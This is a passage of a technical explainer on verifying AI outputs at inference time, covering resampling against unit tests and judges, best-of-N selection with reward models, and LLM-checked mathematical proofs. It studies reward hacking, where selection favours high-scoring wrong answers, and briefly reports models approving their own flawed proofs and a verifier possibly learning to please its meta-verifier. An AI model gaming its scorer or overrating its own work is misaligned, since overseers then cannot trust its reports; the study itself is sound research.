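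The limit varies a good deal between models. Errors accumulated much more slowly with extra attempts for the Code Llama and Command families than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### Better tests and stricter thresholds

HumanEval's problems are tiny by current standards, but the tests in larger benchmarks also pass incorrect code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from real software projects, and an agent must write a patch to fix each one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests by targeting code that the old tests never reached and by generating plausible wrong patches for the new tests to catch. The new tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents, and the top agent's score fell from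 78.8% to 62.2%.

If the stronger tests are right and the original tests accepted every correct patch, 79% of that agent's patches that passed the original tests were correct. About 44% of its wrong patches also passed them, which fits Iyengar's finding that strong models' mistakes are hard to catch.

Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that, before its main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. The count of rejected patches, 2,184 out of 11,041, still depends on the revised tests being fair.

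Human-written tests also have this fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they let incomplete fixes through. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks.

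The two kinds of fault affect resampling differently. If the tests reject half of the correct programs and half of the wrong ones, the system needs twice as many draws, but its ceiling stays the same. However, if a task's tests reject every correct program, any program that passes is wrong. The ceiling for that task is therefore zero, and a larger budget makes it more likely that the system will accept a wrong program.

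If the verifier gives a graded score, a stricter threshold can also raise accuracy in exchange for more draws, without any new tests. The stricter threshold lowers both t and f, and the accuracy ceiling rises if f falls by the larger factor. For example, suppose t falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and f from 0.1 to 0.01. On the question with p = 0.02, the ceiling then rises from 16% to 48%, and the average number of draws rises from 8.6 to 53.

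It is hard to tell from a small trial how far resampling can raise accuracy. With a lenient threshold, accuracy depends on how well the verifier spots the worst candidates, but with a very strict one it depends only on the few candidates with the highest scores. On one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Dorner and colleagues found that several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy when the system chose the best of up to three answers, but their accuracies diverged as the number of answers grew. They also prove that, for the same average number of draws, resampling does at least as well as best-of-N if the verifier's ratio of true to false accepts worsens steadily as the threshold loosens. Resampling is less convenient, though, because nobody can say in advance how many draws a question will need, and the draws are difficult to run in parallel.

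A fixed threshold can also go out of date when the model changes. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from two Llama 3.1 models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. With 16 of the 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. A team using a graded score can therefore correct for a new model by measuring again and moving the threshold, but unit tests return only pass or fail, so they have no threshold to move.

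### Tests that models write themselves

Most programming requests don't come with tests, so an agent often has to write its own. Stroebl and colleagues left open how this would affect their results. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the accept rates needed to estimate the effect. The researchers first removed software issues with weak or overly specific official tests, along with issues whose bug nearly every agent could reproduce. They then had coding agents write tests for the remaining 619 issues and ran those tests on 82,579 patches, about a third of which passed the official tests.

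The last two columns below show the results of the success formula for the measured rates, with p = 0.3. The calculation counts a wrong patch as accepted if its test run had no clear result, so the true ceilings may be a little higher.

| Model writing the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Ceiling at p = 0.3 | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 65% | 4.3 |
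| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 62% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 67% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 56% | 2.4 |

With any of these tests, a pass roughly doubles the chance that a patch is correct, from 30% to around 60%, so about 40% of the patches that pass are still wrong. GPT-5.6-sol rejects the most wrong patches but has a slightly lower ceiling than Claude Opus 5, because it also rejects half of the correct ones.

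The averages hide large differences between issues. In one, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test correctly failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix. But it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and it required an error message that the issue did not mention. The test accepted 49% of the correct patches and rejected 66% of the wrong ones, so at p = 0.3 a pass would raise the chance of a correct patch only to 38%. GPT-5.6-sol did best on the benchmark's strictest measure, with tests that reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on 9.2% of issues.

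### Hard problems and shared blind spots

The success formula applies to one question at a time. Using the average p of a whole benchmark gives too high an estimate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, it gives a pass@10 of 96%, but the actual figure is 61%. Iyengar describes the attempts as correlated, which could be taken to mean that one failure makes the next more likely.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, separate the two possible causes using a public set of answers from a small Llama model, which attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Across all problems, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.40. Nearly all of it came from some problems being harder than others, and about 0.0007 came from a problem's solve rate changing between sessions. Independence within a question therefore looks like a safe assumption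 for ordinary sampling.

As the number of samples grows, majority voting settles on the answer the model gives most often, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems where that answer is right. This explains the wide gap between voting and pass@N on MATH. In Bay and Yearick's data, voting accuracy leveled off at 45% after about 64 samples, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct answer among 256 samples. A good verifier could find many of those correct answers, which is the main reason to use one.

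Adding a different model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and each model solves the same 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, mixing the two would add 5 points to the share of problems solved, but Iyengar found a gain of 1.6 points. Software agents' failures also overlap. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 have not been solved by any of the 175 systems in the benchmark's public records.

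### When more judges make things worse

When there are no tests to run, a language model can act as the judge, and an obvious precaution is to ask several judges and accept the candidate if most of them approve. Iyengar gives the exact condition under which this backfires. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that one judge accepts a correct and a wrong candidate, and T_k and F_k the chances that a majority of k judges does. Asking k judges lowers the precision ceiling if and only if

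F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁,

that is, if the vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is more common among the judges. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of the wrong answers are plausible, and each judge accepts these 75% of the time and the other wrong answers 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts all of the plausible ones and none of the rest. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the panel also accepts that 90%, and with p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

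A panel that accepts more wrong answers than one judge isn't necessarily worse. Suppose instead that each judge accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6. A large panel then accepts every correct answer, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel still accepts more wrong answers.

Both patterns appear in real data. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate by 5.2% for wrong answers and 2.6% for correct ones, in relative terms. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average and the share of problems solved barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The share of questions solved rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

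The extra calls probably helped on GPQA because the judges disagreed about the wrong answers, so a vote could correct individual mistakes. A team can check whether its own judges disagree in this way on a few hundred candidates with known answers before paying for more judges.

### Planning a budget from a small trial

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses these formulas to decide how to spend a budget. It starts from a pilot set of tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task. From these it estimates how difficulty varies, how often the verifier is wrong, and how often different models fail on the same tasks. It then predicts the success rate of every option within the budget, such as a different model, more samples, more judge calls or another threshold, and picks the one with the highest predicted rate.

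Iyengar tested the choices on tasks outside the pilot and compared them with the best choice in hindsight. The shortfall, called regret, was 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on the setting. Each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. "Always use the strongest model" lost 12 points on MATH because a small budget didn't cover even one sample from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the rule returned nothing. SPLIT bought three samples from the smaller model and solved 36% of the problems. "Always use nine judge calls" lost 3.8 points on GPQA, even though extra judges help there, because the calls left less money for candidates.

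The best threshold also depended on the number of patches allowed per issue. With one patch per issue on SWE-bench Verified, filtering with a model that scores patches cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no filter with one patch, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

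These low regrets were achieved with whichever version of SPLIT suited each setting. A version that assumed the same verifier error rates on every issue had a regret of 2.36 points on SWE-bench, hardly better than the 2.62 of a fixed threshold of 0.5. Choosing the version based on the data reduced this to 0.56. The planner is better at ranking options than at forecasting. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, but its regret was 0.54 because most of the error affected all options alike.

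The easiest way to use less of the sampling budget is to stop once a program passes the tests, which requires no planner. Further samples can't make that program more likely to be correct. In simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget and left 5% to 25% of the budget unused. Using the remainder on unsolved problems raised the success rate by roughly half a percentage point.

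SPLIT maximizes the share of tasks solved and treats a wrong program as no worse than none, which is the wrong goal for many uses. In the earlier example with two kinds of question, it would favor as many draws as the budget allows, because the share solved keeps rising toward 47%. If a wrong program loses as many points as a right one earns, the best limit is four draws. If it loses twice as many, even the first draw loses points on average.

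## Best-of-N with a reward model

A reward model gives each candidate a score instead of a pass or fail, so a system can draw N candidates and return the highest-scoring one. Drawing more candidates never lowers the winning score, but it can make the winner less likely to be correct. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) used a small reward model called OASST to choose among Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose to 79.3% as N grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

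Resampling until acceptance doesn't have this problem on a single question, where extra draws only bring the success rate closer to its ceiling.

### The highest score and a high enough score

A threshold treats all passing candidates alike, so the accuracy of the returned answers is an average over every score above the threshold. With best-of-N, the selected candidate's score moves closer to the top of the range as N grows, so accuracy eventually depends only on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct.

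Suppose half of a model's candidates for a question are correct, and the scores fall into three bins.

| Score | Share of correct candidates | Share of wrong candidates | Share of all candidates | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 70% | 42.5% | 18% |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Top | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 33% |

The winner comes from the low bin only if all N candidates are there, which has probability 0.425^N. It comes from the top bin if at least one candidate is there, which has probability 1 − 0.925^N. Otherwise, it comes from the middle bin. Iyengar's formula multiplies the probability that the winner comes from each bin by the share of correct candidates in that bin, then adds the results.

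| N | Winner from low bin | Winner from middle bin | Winner from top bin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 50.0% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 69.9% | 26.8% | 65% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 28.7% | 71.3% | 47% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 34% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

Accuracy rises at first because most low-bin candidates are wrong, and a few extra draws almost always produce a candidate from a higher bin. This gain is nearly exhausted by N = 4. Further draws mainly raise the chance that a top-bin candidate is selected over a middle-bin one, even though the middle-bin candidate is much more likely to be correct.

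The AUROC in this example is 0.74, which doesn't look alarming, yet best-of-N with many candidates does worse than picking one at random. Resampling until a candidate scores at or above the bottom of the middle bin does much better with the same scores, giving 74% accuracy with an average of 1.7 draws. Adding a strict threshold to best-of-N would make its answers less accurate, because winners from the top bin are the least reliable. With 16 candidates, answering only when the winner came from the top bin would mean answering 71% of the time and being right on a third of those answers.

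With real scores, either rule can do better. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, returning the candidate with the highest Weaver score was 86% accurate with four candidates and 93% with 64, compared with about 81% for selection by language model judges. On GPQA, it was about 43% accurate, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. On SWE-bench Verified, with at least two software patches to choose from, taking the highest score beat every threshold Iyengar tried.

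### Why the highest scores can be unreliable

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a version of this formula for continuous scores. Let Q(u) be the share of correct candidates at position u in the score ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 the top. Then

accuracy of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to 1.

The factor N × u^(N−1) puts more weight on the top of the ranking as N grows. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of candidates almost half the time. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, and a drop confined to the top 1% has little effect until N is near 100. Measures that average over all candidates, such as AUROC, can easily miss such a drop.

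Whether Q falls depends on the reward model's largest errors. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error. The table shows, for three error distributions of unit scale, how many times more likely an answer of quality 1 is to get a given high score than an answer of quality 0.

| Error distribution | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
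| Gaussian | 90 | 13,000 | approaches the best possible quality |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 | levels off below the best |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.2 | 1.5 | returns to the quality of a random candidate |

With Gaussian errors, a very large error is so much rarer than a slightly smaller one that extreme scores come almost entirely from good answers, whereas with Student's t errors, huge errors are common enough that an extreme score is nearly as likely to come from a bad answer as from a good one. Even with Gaussian errors, best-of-N can do worse than random selection if the scores of bad answers vary more than those of good ones. The three-bin example has this greater spread, since wrong candidates reach the top bin twice as often as correct ones.

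On real data, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all in code generation. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, but with 32 responses per question, they couldn't have seen a decline that starts at N = 100.

Another test used four reward models to score 256 answers per question on MATH-500 and GSM8K. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the accuracy curves showed a statistically clear decline. When they saw only the answer, the Tulu reward model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64 and fell 6 points by N = 256. Replacing the missing question with a masked one reduced the drop to an insignificant 0.8 points, so the unfamiliar input format probably did more harm than the missing information.

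### How much an imperfect reward model costs

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the authors ask how close any selection method can come to an ideal selector, such as one that returns only correct answers. Their result depends on two quantities:

- The reward error, ε², is the mean squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward. The mean is over candidates drawn from the base model, the model that writes the answers.
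- The coverage coefficient, C, measures how far the ideal selector departs from the base model. For each answer, divide the probability that the ideal selector returns it by the probability that the base model writes it. C is the average of this ratio over the answers the ideal selector returns.

This is another use of "coverage", and here lower values are better. If answers are either right or wrong and the base model is right with probability p, an ideal selector that keeps the correct answers in their original proportions has C = 1/p.

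Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method, there are cases in which the expected reward falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

For example, suppose 4% of the candidates are correct, so C is 25. The reward model gives a score of 1 to every correct candidate and also to wrong answers that make up 1% of all candidates. The rest get 0. The reward error is 0.01, and the bound is 12.5 percentage points. The actual loss is 20 points, because one in five of the candidates with a score of 1 is wrong and no selection method can distinguish these from the correct ones.

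The bound describes the worst case, so another reward model with the same average error may do much less harm. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that even a perfect reward model does not help if the base model hardly ever produces a good answer.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, it is

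C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²).

The term divided by N shrinks as the system draws more candidates, because a good one is more likely to be among them. The square-root term grows because best-of-N can return a rare candidate up to N times as often as the base model writes it. A wrong answer that appears once in 1,000 draws on average and scores 1 instead of 0 adds 0.001 to the reward error. With 1,000 draws, it has a 63% chance of appearing, and best-of-N then returns it if all the other candidates score lower.

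The best N balances the two parts, and beyond that N the growing part dominates. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow this way, so the growth isn't only a weakness of the proof. They also show that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible method even with the best N. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the reward error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the best possible method's loss by a factor of about 32, but best-of-N's loss by a factor of only 10.

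Questions with right and wrong answers are an important exception. If the ideal selector keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, it never makes any answer more than 1/p times as likely as the base model does, where p is the base model's probability of answering correctly. With such a limit, best-of-N is close to optimal when N is well chosen. But N is hard to choose because the best value can vary between questions and depends on errors that nobody has measured.

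### An algorithm that limits the pull of high scores

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It has a caution setting, β, which is separate from N, and works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the candidates' average excess over the cutoff equals β. A candidate with a score below λ has an excess of zero.
3. Go through candidates one by one. Reject any that score below λ, and accept each of the others with probability (score − λ) / (highest possible score − λ).
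4. Return the first candidate accepted. If there is none, return one more draw from the base model.

The theory uses a fresh set of candidates for step 3. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first set and fell back on best-of-N if the algorithm accepted none of the candidates.

Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the maximum score is 1. If β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.6, because the excesses over the cutoff are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.1. The algorithm accepts the candidate scoring 0.9 with probability 75% and the one scoring 0.7 with probability 25%. If β is 0.3, the cutoff falls to 0.3, and the algorithm accepts the top three with probabilities in the ratio 3:2:1. Best-of-N would return the candidate scoring 0.9 every time.

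The algorithm limits over-optimization by capping how much more likely an answer can become than it was under the base model. With β at 0.1 and a cutoff of 0.6, the cap is a factor of 0.4/0.1, or four. If the base model writes a wrong answer with a perfect score once in 1,000 draws, the algorithm returns it about four times in 1,000. Increasing N makes the cutoff more precise and makes the algorithm more likely to accept a candidate, but it doesn't raise the cap.

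With the right β, the loss matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. But the right β depends on C and ε², which are usually unknown, so a designer still has to tune it.

### Results with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per question and compared their algorithm with best-of-8,192. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy, compared with a single answer from the base model, for two of their four reward models: OASST (1.4 billion parameters) and ARMO-RM, the largest.

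| Base model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |

With the OASST reward model, best-of-8,192 does worse than not selecting, and the new algorithm prevents this. With ARMO-RM, best-of-N does slightly better on three of the models and much better on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern on the harder MATH problems. With OASST, best-of-N lowers its accuracy by 20.1%, while the new algorithm raises it by 10.3%. With ARMO-RM, best-of-N raises accuracy by 102.1% and the new algorithm raises it by 91.4%.

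The comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the table uses the best β for each case but fixes N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen, which their theory predicts for right-or-wrong answers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that InferenceTimePessimism protects against an N that is much too large, but not that its best performance is higher than that of best-of-N. Replacing OASST with ARMO-RM helped far more than changing the selection rule.

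One GSM8K question suggests why best-of-N with ARMO-RM needs so little protection against high-scoring wrong answers. Of Gemma-2-2B's answers to that question, the one ARMO-RM scored highest was correct. Best-of-N is therefore practically certain to be right on that question once N is large enough, and a cautious rule only loses some of the benefit.

### Does best-of-N look better when judged by win rate?

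Block, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, later partly disputed its case against best-of-N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that expected reward is often the wrong measure. For a chat response or a story, nobody observes a true numerical reward. Instead, people or models judge which of two responses is better, and developers train reward models on these comparisons.

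They measure performance by win rate, the chance that the selected response beats a fresh response from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. They also replace squared error with pairwise error, which is roughly how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two typical responses is better. Doubling every score changes the squared error, but not the pairwise error or the candidate that best-of-N returns.

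Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This is possible because win rate ignores how much better or worse a response is. Suppose the base model's responses are all worth 5 points. A selector that returns a 6-point response nine times out of ten and a 0-point response otherwise has a win rate of 90% and an average reward of 5.4. If the better responses were worth 10 points instead of 6, the average reward would rise to 9, but the win rate would still be 90%. Huang and colleagues showed that best-of-N is suboptimal using cases where rare responses have a large effect on average reward, and these responses barely affect the win rate.

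Over-optimization doesn't disappear, however. The bound on best-of-N's loss still includes a term that grows with N and is proportional to the pairwise error. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant with a second parameter, M. It draws N candidates, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 4 and N = 64, it picks at random from the best 16. When N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-N.

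As N grows, the variant becomes a threshold that adapts to the question, because it accepts any candidate in the top 1/M of the base model's score distribution. In the three-bin example with unlimited candidates, accuracy is 73% for M = 2 and 66% for M = 4, compared with 33% for best-of-N. M = 16 is too large to improve on best-of-N, because the top sixteenth of candidates all come from the top bin.

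Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a loss in win rate many times larger than their variant's, even with the best β. This is also a worst-case result, and they support their argument with proofs rather than experiments. Conversely, they show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward. If a rare terrible answer does serious harm, a good win rate offers little assurance, and the analysis by Huang and colleagues is more relevant.

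The two papers hardly disagree about questions with right and wrong answers. If the base model's accuracy is p and the selected answers' accuracy is a, the win rate is ½ + (a − p)/2, so for a given base model, accuracy and win rate rise together. Both papers find that best-of-N is close to optimal for these questions when N is chosen well. Both also measure the reward model's error on typical responses, which is weak evidence of its error on the rare responses selected when N is large.

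### Other remedies

Yu and colleagues reduce the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. Its predictions are worse on answers unlike its training data, so the size of its error indicates how unusual an answer is. When choosing an answer, the system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. Training the network requires questions but not their correct answers.

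They trained the network only on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

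The penalty helps on all three benchmarks, but on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard the best results come from ignoring the reward and returning the most typical answer. OASST's scores made selection worse on those two, so these results don't show that the penalty would improve selection with a strong reward model. The method would also penalize a correct but unusual solution.

Soft best-of-N is a simpler method that picks a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a higher probability. A sharpness setting controls how strongly it favors them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies it as a compromise between sampling from the base model and always taking the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions and 60 test cases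 repeated ten times. Moderate sharpness gave better outcomes than always taking the highest score, though the paper calls the improvement modest. No single setting was best for both measures of performance under every type of error.

The best remedy may also depend on how far the designer lets the system depart from the base model. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) studied imperfect pass-or-fail verifiers with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Rejection sampling methods worked better than best-of-N when the output had to stay close to the base model, but worse when it could move further away.

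### Choosing N

Several methods choose N separately for each question by weighing the likely gain from another candidate against the compute it requires. The gain shrinks quickly as N grows. Going from four candidates to five raises the top-scoring candidate's average position in the score ranking from the 80th to the 83rd percentile, while going from 64 to 65 raises it by 0.02 percentile points.

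The algorithm in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) estimates the upper end of the score distribution from the candidates so far, and uses the estimate to decide whether another draw is worth the computation. *BEACON* (2025) updates its estimate after each draw. It stops sooner when each sample takes more computation or the best score is already high, and later when scores vary widely. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also chooses the number of candidates by trading off reward against computation.

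These rules can reduce the number of samples needed, but they rely on the reward model's scores, so they can't detect when those scores stop tracking correctness. In the three-bin example, a top-bin score would be the strongest reason to stop, even though two-thirds of the candidates in that bin are wrong.

Detecting over-optimization requires questions with known answers. Gui and colleagues split such questions in half and use one half to check whether the highest-scoring candidates are correct less often than average. If they are, they use that half to choose a cap on N and test the cap on the other half. The check reliably predicted where a cap would help, but no better than ordinary ranking accuracy did. The cap was competitive with soft best-of-N.

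A team can make the same kind of measurement without a separate experiment for each N. With 256 scored candidates per question, it can calculate best-of-N accuracy for every N up to 256. If accuracy rises to a single peak, the best N is where adding another candidate stops helping. But a curve that is still rising at 256 is not evidence that best-of-1,000 is safe, because the candidates that would win at that size may be too rare to appear among the 256.

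## Proof-writing systems that withhold what they cannot verify

In mathematics, a verifier can be made that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Lean is a programming language for proofs. A statement in Lean is a type, a proof is an object of that type, and a small program called the kernel checks that the two match. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example that proves b = a from the assumption that a = b. The writer enters short commands called tactics, Lean turns them into a full proof object, and the kernel accepts or rejects it, regardless of any persuasive wording. Lean lets writers put "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a complete proof must not contain it.

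Lean's false accept rate is practically zero for the theorem as stated. The resampling formula therefore gives a precision ceiling of 100%, and a system can make any number of attempts. But mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary language, and *OpenProver* (2026) notes that translating a proof into Lean is often harder than finding it.

The alternative is to have a language model check the proof as a referee would. The model can read proofs in any field, but it can accept a wrong one.

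### DeepSeekMath-V2: 64 checks per proof

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs and check them. When checking a proof, the model lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. In training, the model received more reward for a check the closer its score was to an expert's.

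The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist. After they added the meta-verifier to the verifier's training, the average rating it gave the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Some of that rise may only reflect the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than more accurate ones.

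For the hardest problems, the system works as follows:

1. Write 64 proofs and check each one 64 times.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, and pair each with eight of its checks, preferring those that report a fault.
3. Write a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs and add it to the pool.
4. Repeat for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, a problem that uses all 16 rounds takes about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks.

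A majority vote of judges can lower precision, but a rule that requires all 64 checks to pass can't accept more wrong proofs than a single check does. The rule helps more when flaws are easier to notice. If each check independently has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, the proof passes all 64 about 0.1% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, it passes 53% of the time. Even at the 0.1% rate, if the model generates 8,000 flawed proofs for a problem it can't solve, about ten would pass.

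False alarms matter just as much. If each check wrongly finds fault with a correct proof 2% of the time, only 27% of correct proofs pass all 64 checks, which is a good reason to train the verifier not to report faults that don't exist.

Experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem from three competitions. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

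DeepSeekMath-V2 has no rule for abstaining, so the experts graded its top-scoring proof even when no proof passed all the checks. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the other four the model typically found the real faults in its own proofs. If no proof for those four problems passed all 64, a rule of returning only proofs that pass every check would have given an answer rate of 83% (20 of 24) and a selective accuracy of 100%. With only 20 answers, the true accuracy could still be as low as 86%.

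### Aletheia: giving up after a limit

Google DeepMind's Aletheia withholds solutions it cannot verify. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, all built on the Gemini Deep Think model and working in ordinary language. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser repairs them. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. One approval is enough, although the verifier may make several model calls to reach it.

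Separating writing from checking seems to help. Feng and colleagues found that once they separated the final solution from the working behind it, the model noticed flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long train of thought makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. Shao and colleagues found that their model approved its own proofs when it wrote and graded them in one response, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. *QED* (2026) describes another proof-writing system, which keeps its prover and verifier in separate contexts, and reports circular reasoning when they shared one.

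The table shows Aletheia's answer rate and selective accuracy on four sets of problems. The Erdős figures come from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), and the FirstProof figures come from *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

| Problems | Answer rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad level) | 29 of 30 | 96% |
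| FutureMath Basic (PhD-level exercises) | under 60% | over 82% |
| Erdős problems, any valid reading | 212 of 700 | 31.5% |
| Erdős problems, intended reading | 212 of 700 | 6.5% |
| FirstProof, agent A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| FirstProof, agent B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

Aletheia scored higher overall than Deep Think on FutureMath, even though it declined to answer some problems. A chart from Google DeepMind (2026) shows a score of about 46% for Aletheia and about 38% for Deep Think at its best compute setting.

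The compute figures are all relative. Aletheia's compute use varies by problem, and the team can't fix it in advance. Of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia solved as intended, Deep Think solved eight with the same base model and about twice the compute. That comparison favors Aletheia because it leaves out any problems that only Deep Think might have solved. On FirstProof, every solution took more compute than Aletheia's solution to Erdős Problem 1051, and Problem 7 took about ten times as much as the largest earlier run.

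### Why two-thirds of the Erdős proofs were wrong

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed there as open. It returned 212 responses. Mathematicians could mark 200 of them as right or wrong, and 137 of those had fundamental flaws.

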